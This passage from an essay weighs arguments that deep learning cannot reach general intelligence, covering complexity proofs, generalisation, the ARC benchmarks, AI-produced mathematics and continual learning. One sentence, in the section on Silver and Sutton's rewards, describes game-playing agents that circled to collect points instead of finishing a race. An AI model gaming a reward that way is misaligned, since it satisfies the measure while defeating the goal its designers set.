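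Van Rooij and colleagues link the two problems by supposing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. They give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as though these were human behaviour, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this many times. If a perfect program exists, the method should sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if it succeeds in only 1% of runs, the probability of 500 failures in a row is under 1%. If no small program can beat chance, none of the runs will produce one. The best result therefore shows which of the two cases holds, so the fast method would solve a problem that should have no fast solution.

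Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that does not capture human behaviour even approximately. They expect such systems to look human in casual tests but fail more rigorous ones, and they think the same applies to single abilities such as language or perception.

### Why the proof does not apply to human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the link between the two problems. An engineer needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof needs one that works on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method could learn well from human behaviour and still be useless on those examples. Subject to the usual assumptions, van Rooij and colleagues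 have proved only that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Human behaviour is much more regular than the output of a hash function. Cryptographers design hash functions to scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the pattern from examples, whereas people's chess moves follow the rules of chess and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A method that cannot learn a hash function might therefore still learn a human task such as writing a letter.

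Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that machines have already learned. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour, so one could replace "AGI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", which networks have done well since 2012, and reach the same conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may work for very simple situations, and they might count ImageNet as one. But Guerzhoy gives an even simpler example, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for pictures of any size, yet the proof would make it intractable too.

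Existing systems also seem to pass the theorem's very low bar for at least one kind of human behaviour. Chinchilla typically gave about 14% probability to the token that a person had written next, whereas a random choice among tens of thousands of tokens would give it less than 0.01%. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that predicting ordinary text is only a small part of human behaviour. That may be true, but they would then have to show that the rest is hard to learn, and their proof does not show this.

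One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard as hash functions. Guerzhoy doubts that people really do this for arbitrary algorithms, and points out that the learning problem would be easier if the data included their written working. A human-like system also doesn't need to discover a hash function from its inputs and outputs, because people cannot do that either. People compute hash functions by following instructions, which a system could also learn to do.

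A successful repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* objects more broadly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem. The objection is slightly overstated, since modern encryption relies on some problems being hard in practice, but a hardness proof for a whole class of problems is weak evidence about any particular problem in it.

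### No free lunch

In 1996, David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, when averaged over every possible pattern. This "no free lunch" theorem appears to rule out general learning. Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem in 1997 about methods that search for the best solution to a problem.

The learning theorem is easy to check on a small example. Suppose each of the eight three-bit strings has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen six of the labels. The other two could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1, all of which fit the six known labels. If the learner predicts 0 and 0, it gets two, one, one and none right in those four cases, an average of one out of two. Any other prediction has the same average. A deep network therefore does no better on average than a coin toss, or than a method that always predicts the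 opposite of what the network would.

The no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method beats guessing across all possible tasks, does not show that machine learning cannot produce general intelligence. The theorem covers every learner, including a brain, so an argument from it against machine learning would also apply to people. The definitions of AGI in use require only the range of tasks that people can do or learn. Chollet also describes a wider ability, "universality", which would cover any task that a system could practically tackle in our universe. He notes that even this is different from the "any task at all" of the theorem.

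The theorem also gives equal weight to every pattern, and nearly all possible patterns are random noise. Real tasks have regularities. In a photograph, for example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. Convolutional networks have these regularities built into their design, which researchers call an inductive bias, so they learn from photographs much faster than a method without such a bias. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the theorem alongside known exceptions for some continuous problems and for coevolution, in which candidate solutions compete with one another.

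The theorem is still a useful warning that a learner can do well only if its inductive bias suits the world it learns about. Whether the biases of transformers suit everything that general intelligence requires depends on what the world is like, so it can't be settled by the theorem.

### How much of a cap the proofs establish

None of these results settles whether there is a limit to what the current paradigm can achieve. Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts arguments against language models by whether they concern what any computer can compute, what it can compute quickly, what a network can represent, or what it can learn. Many of the arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be making a stronger claim. Mathematics helps least with questions about learning, because the answers depend on what people do and what data about their behavior look like.

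The physicist Roger Penrose makes an argument that would limit all ordinary computers, not just neural networks. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks that mathematicians can see the truth of such statements, and so are not following formal rules. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know that the rules are consistent, which they often don't. If Penrose is right, symbolic and neurosymbolic systems face the same limit, so his argument gives no reason to prefer them to deep learning.

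Guerzhoy also argues from the fact that physical processes on Earth produced beings that use language. If producing such beings is intractable for any physical process, either a nearly impossible event happened or most computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard, and he finds the second easier to believe. It is even easier to believe that producing them was never intractable, because a particular problem can be much easier than the worst case of its type. But evolution did not copy samples of human behaviour, and it had billions of years. Its success is good evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, but much weaker evidence that training on human data can produce it.

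## Whether trained networks can handle what they were not trained on

The mathematical results leave open how well networks generalise, which means how well they do on cases that differ from their training data. Critics have argued since the 1990s that deep learning will fall short here. Their argument has three premises:

1. A neural network fits a curve to its training examples, so it is reliable only on cases similar to them.
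2. General intelligence requires dealing with cases that are unlike the training data.
3. More data and larger networks widen the range of familiar cases but do not help with unfamiliar ones.

If all three are true, deep learning on its own is capped, however far developers scale it.

### Marcus and the odd numbers

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) lists ten weaknesses of the method and traces many of them to poor generalisation. His clearest evidence is a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks on the binary-copying task described earlier, using only even numbers. They could then copy some even numbers they had not seen but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

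This failure comes from the training procedure. Backpropagation changes the weight on an input in proportion to the value of that input. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so training on even numbers never changes the weights leading from that digit.

A network that applies the same weights to every digit does not have this problem, because what it learns about copying the other digits also works for the last one. Convolutional networks similarly share weights across a picture, and Marcus accepts that this lets them recognise an object that has moved. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he grants that engineers could find many ways to solve the even-number problem, but objects that each deals with one kind of case and that nobody has a general solution.

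Some of Marcus's other examples no longer hold. He defined a "schmister" as a sister aged between 10 and 21, and wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstract idea from such a definition. Language models now do this routinely. They can also answer questions such as whether a polyester shirt would make a good salad, which, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to do with deep learning. However, Marcus qualified most of his ten points with "thus far", and wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many". These successes also don't refute the third premise, because the models were trained on far more text, which may have made more cases familiar.

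### Chollet's database

Chollet applies the argument to language models in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a network as an "interpolative database" that cannot change after training. In his account, a language model stores millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt retrieves one of them or a blend of several. If someone asks the model to explain how to sort a list and to answer in the style of a pirate, it combines a stored fact about programming with a stored way of talking.

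François Chollet describes deep networks as capable of "local generalisation", meaning they can handle new inputs that are close to their training data. People are also capable of "extreme generalisation", coping with situations they have never met using little or no new data. An engineer can use physics to work out how to land a rocket on the moon in one or a few attempts, whereas a network trained by trial and error might need millions of attempts.

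Chollet predicts that a model's success on a problem will depend on how familiar the problem is, regardless of how hard it is. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilograms of steel and one kilogram of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the version of this question in which the weights are equal. Developers corrected the answer, but he thinks such patches don't fix the underlying fault. He also says language models add numbers correctly only about 70% of the time without a calculator, because they guess from similar sums instead of carrying digits. Models had grown at least 10,000-fold since he first described these problems in 2017, but he saw no progress on them.

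### What interpolation means in many dimensions

Marcus and Chollet both say that networks interpolate between known examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. On a line, if the training examples are at 2 and 8, then 5 is between them and 11 is outside. With more dimensions, a point usually counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages with no negative weights. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

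*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new examples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. To be inside, an example must at least lie between the lowest and highest training values on every measurement. Suppose there are 100 training examples and the measurements are independent. The chance that a new example is within the training range on one measurement is 99/101, or 98%. With ten measurements, the chance that it is within range on all of them is 82%. With 100 it is 14%, and with 1,000 it is about two in a billion. Even a small photograph has thousands of measurements, because each pixel has its own brightness and colour.

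More data would not help much. A theorem shows that, for points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, it takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples before a new point is likely to fall inside their hull. That is about 11 trillion examples when d is 100. Real photographs are more regular than this, so Balestriero and colleagues also put ImageNet pictures through a trained network that describes each one with 512 numbers, then looked at a few of those numbers at a time. With ten numbers, 90% of the new pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

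*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed out that new images fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when they come from the same source. Networks classify such images well, so being outside the hull cannot by itself make them fail.

This does not refute Chollet, who means interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie. Suppose that surface is a circle, with a training point every ten degrees. A new point at 15 degrees is between two neighbours along the circle, but it is outside the hull because the straight line joining them passes inside the circle. A network that gets this point right is extrapolating by Balestriero and colleagues' definition and interpolating by Chollet's.

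Chollet's definition of interpolation is closer to what people mean when they say networks only interpolate, but it is much harder to test. Nobody can specify the surface on which all language or mathematics lies, so a critic could call any success interpolation after the fact. Testing the argument therefore requires problems that its supporters agree in advance are unfamiliar.

### Apple's puzzles

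*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models on four puzzles instead of mathematics tests that they might have seen in training. The puzzles could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never go on top of a smaller one.

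Solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The player must move all the smaller disks off the largest one before moving it, then move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed at 10 per move | Chance of no mistake at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
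| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. But it and the other models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote more reasoning at first and then less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

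The models also failed a much shorter puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. With three pairs, the puzzle takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the larger versions. This explanation fits Chollet's claim that familiarity matters more than difficulty.

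*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, blames the design of the test. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. The river puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people. When Lawsen asked the models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

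The output limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the full answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid writing too much. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They also point out that with eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves, well before they ran out of space.

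Occasional mistakes could account for much of the collapse, as with the long proofs discussed earlier. Shojaee and colleagues tested one source of mistakes by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed. Occasional mistakes could still explain much of the collapse, because a model can make them without any randomness.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, so the length of the answers was not the whole problem. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat were much harder for it, because very few sequences of moves work.

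Breaking a long task into small steps can help a great deal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system gave language models one step at a time and used voting to catch errors. The Apple study is therefore good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one go, but weak evidence of a limit on what systems built from such models can do.

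### The first two versions of ARC

Chollet, who views intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test adaptation to new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The table gives a simple invented example in which each number is a colour and 0 is an empty cell.

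| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, top row | 2 0 0 | 0 4 0 | 5 0 6 |
| Input, middle row | 0 3 0 | 0 4 0 | 0 0 6 |
| Input, bottom row | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 7 0 |
| Output, top row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | ? |
| Output, middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 4 0 | ? |
| Output, bottom row | 2 3 0 | 1 4 0 | ? |

The rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column and stack up. The answer is therefore 0 0 0 in the top row, 0 0 6 in the middle and 5 7 6 at the bottom. Colours 5, 6 and 7 do not appear in the examples, so a solver cannot find the answer by looking up what happened to them before.

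GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of ARC in 2020. Four years later GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored about 5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test was still unbeaten after five years, although a public competition that year raised the best score on the private puzzles from 33% to 55.5%. Some of the best entries used a network to guide a search for a program that fitted the examples. Others trained the network a little more on each puzzle before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% on a different hidden set by reasoning at length.

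These results support the third premise as a claim about pure scaling, which had achieved almost nothing on ARC, but not as a claim about deep learning as a whole. The o3 model was also a deep network, and it did better because of reinforcement learning and reasoning time.

The second version, released in March 2025, had harder puzzles, and leading models scored under 5% on it at first. Models took about a year to score well on it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system combining several models had reached 72.9% on it, at $38.90 per puzzle, and 94.5% on the first version.

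Some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. NVARC, the winning entry in the 2025 competition, was trained on 103,000 artificial puzzles made by mixing concepts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report, warns of new kinds of contamination, in which models benefit from training on closely related material even if they haven't seen the test itself. It concludes that AI reasoning still depends on how well training covers the subject.

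### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and each level combines what the earlier ones introduced. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used by the organisers to test models, and another 55 are for the competition.

The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines each level's score as the human action count divided by the player's, squared, and gives later levels more weight. If people typically need 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model gets 25% for that level. If it needs 200, it gets 1%. A model can therefore score close to zero by finishing levels very slowly as well as by not finishing them.

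The best score at the release was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model carries forward only the notes it saves and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The other harness uses the context management that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserves the hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations to make room for more.

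The choice of harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management even when its reasoning setting was "none". The site also corrects its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, because Sol had used the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

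But the harness does not explain everything. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving reasoning and compressing conversations had tripled the company's scores before Astra came out. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would still give only about 23%. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the second one is arguably closer to how people play, since people remember why they made their last move.

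Astra's play is hard to reconcile with the picture of a static database. It wrote its own shorthand for each game's rules, objects and plans, and with the second harness it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they have worked out a game's mechanics. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

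OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much practice it had on the public games or others like them. When ARC Prize released the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still gives the games' fixed rules and closed goals as its reason for not calling Astra AGI. The games do not test whether a system can invent something when nobody has set a goal. The announcement, which Chollet reviewed before publication, nevertheless calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". His textbook says scaling had brought no progress on generalization.

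### Mathematics as a test of novelty

Models can be tested on mathematics problems that are new even to experts. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists mostly of unpublished problems with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of the problems, but agreed not to train on them. Because the problems have known solutions, a high score shows skill at research-level mathematics but not the ability to go beyond what people already know.

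First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, used research questions whose solutions their authors had not yet published. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says that entrants had a week to get their AI models to answer ten of them. However, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Open problems are a stricter test, if they really are open. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten that had been unsolved for decades. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. This was useful, but retrieving existing solutions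 doesn't show that a network can solve new problems.

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, and that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics or for this problem.

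OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. On 6 October, the company published its largest release, 722 manuscripts covering 372 results from an unreleased model.

### How much of the new mathematics is verified

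Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted what OpenAI claimed a few days after the release.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Results published | 372 |
| Results claimed as full solutions | 63% |
| Results claimed as solutions of special cases | 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
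| Manuscripts repaired | 14 |

The published results therefore cover about 9% of the problems, and the claimed full solutions about 6%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the others are general proofs.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error in one paper led to all three withdrawals because the other two papers depended on the same argument. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%. It quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

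Some papers are very hard for people to check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Lean confirms that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what its authors say it proves. If someone means to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but writes "some" instead of "every", Lean will accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote their analysis, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements in the October release matched the original problems.

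OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, has caused confusion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. In late October, OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof.

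### What the critics can still say

At least some of this mathematics is very likely new, since the alternative would require an extraordinary number of errors. Critics can still reply that the models only combine known methods, as Chollet's database combines programming with pirate talk, but human mathematicians also build most proofs this way. If combining known methods is enough to solve problems that experts left open for decades, then interpolation in this broad sense is much less of a limit than the first premise suggests. Critics would then have to name something general intelligence requires that no combination of familiar ideas could provide.

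A better reply is that mathematics and games suit the current paradigm unusually well. A computer can check many of the answers, so reinforcement learning can train a network in advance on much of the range of problems it will face. Marcus's 2018 examples of problems outside deep learning's reach included how to repair a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. A language model can now give sensible advice about this, but a robot doing the repair may meet spokes, knots and damage unlike anything in its training, with no automatic check on whether each step was right. Success at proving theorems is weak evidence of how well it would cope.

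The evidence therefore counts heavily against the view that trained networks are generally unable to handle new problems, but their ability may still be limited in areas where they get little practice and mistakes are hard to detect. OpenAI could help settle how much familiarity matters by publishing the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, as Sutherland has asked. If the failures are concentrated in subjects with little published work, even where experts consider the problems fairly easy, that would support Chollet's explanation. If the model mostly failed on the problems that mathematicians consider hardest, his explanation would look much weaker.

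## Whether a system that stops learning after training can be general

A new employee who can't do part of a job usually learns it within a few weeks, from practice and a few corrections, and can still do it a year later. A language model's weights are fixed at release, so it cannot retain a lesson in the same way. Training it also took far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Critics conclude that it lacks something essential to general intelligence, however much it learned in training.

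Patel thinks this is already limiting the use of AI at work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says that the models lack necessary abilities, and he rejects the explanation that businesses are just slow to adopt new technology.

Critics make two separate complaints, that deep learning systems stop learning after training and that they learn inefficiently. A self-driving system may keep learning for years but need enormous amounts of practice, while a language model may pick up a rule from three examples and lose it when the conversation ends.

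### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

Developers could keep training a model after release, but training on something new can destroy what a network learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. In task A the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at 0, and training on task A raises them to 1. The unit then trains on task B alone until it gets the right answer, which raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1 because the second input is 0. On task A, the unit now outputs 4 instead of 2.

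| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After one step on B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After many steps on B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The last row shows that one pair of weights can do both tasks. Training on B alone did not find them because, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, nothing in the loss for the new task favours keeping the old one. Mixing in examples of A would solve the problem here. But a language model's old tasks include everything it learned from trillions of tokens, so retraining on all of it for each small update would take a great deal of compute. Making the weights harder to change protects old knowledge but also slows new learning, a trade-off researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

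Sutton sees forgetting as a failure of generalisation. When learning task B changes a network's answer to task A, what it learned has carried over to A, but harmfully. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in it makes the effect on other problems good.

### Fifty hours and 200 million miles

Learner drivers in Florida must log 50 hours of supervised driving. Transformer compares this with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars have travelled, plus billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a learner would cover 1,500 miles in those 50 hours, so Waymo's system has driven over 130,000 times as far on the road.

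This comparison exaggerates the difference. Waymo's total includes all the miles its cars have driven since they became good enough to carry passengers, and the company needs a much better driver than one who has just passed a test. The learner has also had 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Those years contain about 80,000 waking hours, while driving 200 million miles at 30 miles an hour takes about 6.7 million hours. By this count, which leaves out simulated miles, Waymo's system has had only about 80 times as much experience as the learner.

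The pattern is similar for language. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by age 13, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly a trillion words, or 10,000 times as many.

Evolution also gave the child a head start. Newborns, for example, already prefer patterns that look like faces. Marblestone suggests that people may be better than machines only at learning the things that matter in the human world, not at learning in general. But the size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution can have passed on directly. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Genes can specify how the brain is organised and how it learns, but not the strength of every connection or a skill such as driving.

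A fairer test would treat pretraining as the machine's equivalent of evolution and childhood. It would give a person and a pretrained model the same new task and the same amount of practice, then compare their skill. The ARC-AGI-3 games come close to this, and Astra needed fewer actions than people. But the games do not test whether Astra would remember anything a month later.

Inefficient learning also matters less when many machines can share the result. Sutton points out that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but developers could train one machine and copy it. Waymo can spread the cost of its training over every car it runs. Developers can't spread the cost of lessons that apply to only one office, such as what a particular client likes. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far too large and varied for developers to teach a system everything in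 advance, so the system must keep learning wherever it is used.

### Sutton and Silver's case for experience

Besides objecting that language models forget, Sutton told Patel that in normal use nothing shows a model whether it said the right thing, so it would have nothing to learn from even if its weights could change. He also said that a model has no goal in the world and does not adjust when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that predicting the next token consists of making predictions and adjusting to surprises. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, whereas an agent needs to predict how the world will respond to its actions.

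Patel also pointed out that reinforcement learning had given models the goal of solving mathematics problems. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be calculated, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. But developers already train models on computer code using feedback from running the programs, so his objection applies much more strongly to what models do after release than to how they are trained.

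In many jobs the reward comes too late to show which action earned it. Sutton's solution is temporal difference learning, which he helped invent. The system learns to predict how well things will turn out, and treats a rise in that prediction as a reward. If a chess program raises its estimate of winning from 50% to 60% after taking a piece, it can reinforce the move without waiting for the end of the game. Someone starting a company could likewise learn from signs of progress years before making any money.

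Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, set out a broader programme. They want agents that:

- learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation
- act through computers, instruments and robots as well as by talking to people
- get rewards from the consequences of their actions
- plan by predicting those consequences.

The third point matters because a model trained to please human judges cannot discover a strategy whose value the judges do not see. For example, an expert might reject a strange recipe for a cake that people would enjoy. Silver and Sutton would reward the system based on what people said after eating the cake. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps, with the user's feedback correcting the formula. Choosing these rewards is difficult. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment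 in which programs playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. This shows how far a system can go beyond its human examples by learning from experience. But it also supports Patel's view, which Sutton disputes, that human knowledge can be a good starting point.

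David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a new company that hopes to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without human examples. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and beat the strongest specialised programs. According to Transformer, the company has no product and probably won't have one for some time.

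AlphaZero is encouraging, but it worked on an unusually easy kind of problem. It had the exact rules, could play millions of games, and always received the result of each game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this type did not move from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models handle a much wider range of tasks, and Ineffable would have to find another way to achieve that range.

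After thinking over the interview, Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation.

### Whether a model can learn to learn by imitation

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't, in practice, become a continual learner by copying one. Suppose a transformer watches another network learn the Atari game Breakout over a million training steps, and learns to predict each move. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights. It may be able to play like the other network at a stage it saw, but to keep improving in the same way, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes accepts that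 an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this.

He makes the same argument about people. A language model can imitate someone who has spent a month studying a branch of mathematics, because its training text includes the results of such study. He doubts that it can imitate the process of learning well enough to master a field that is not in its training data.

Byrnes would test this by training a model on text with everything about linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject and unlimited space for notes. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions or extend the subject. Linear algebra is a long chain of ideas that build on one another. Eigenvectors, for example, make sense only to someone who understands matrices. As a person works through a textbook, their brain gradually changes, and pages that were once gibberish become easy to read. The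 model, whose weights stay fixed, has to work out the whole chain again in each pass through its layers.

One commenter replies that a model can write down what it has worked out, so its next pass can start from a short explanation, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it can easily use. Reasoning steps overcome the limit on a single pass in the same way. Byrnes answers that the notes are like another textbook, which the model must still understand with the same weights. He accepts that a model could imitate any computer by writing enough steps, but says it might do so without understanding the calculation, and he does not think this is a realistic way to learn a subject.

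According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Some evidence against him comes from DeepMind, where researchers in 2022 trained a transformer on records of other programs learning simple games. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved by trial and error on new versions of those games. Byrnes hesitates to take the result at face value. The new games were also very similar to the old ones, so this is a long way from learning a new science. OpenAI's mathematical results, most of which came after Byrnes's post, are impressive, but most answer questions people had already posed in existing terms.

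Byrnes's claim concerns only what a model can acquire by imitation. It leaves open whether developers could give the model a separate way to update its weights, though he doubts this would work for language models. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, also thinks models lack continual learning. He told Patel in October 2025 that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember, and that models have no equivalent of sleep, which seems to turn a day's events into lasting memories. But he expects researchers to solve this and the other remaining problems in about a decade.

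### Context, notes and new releases

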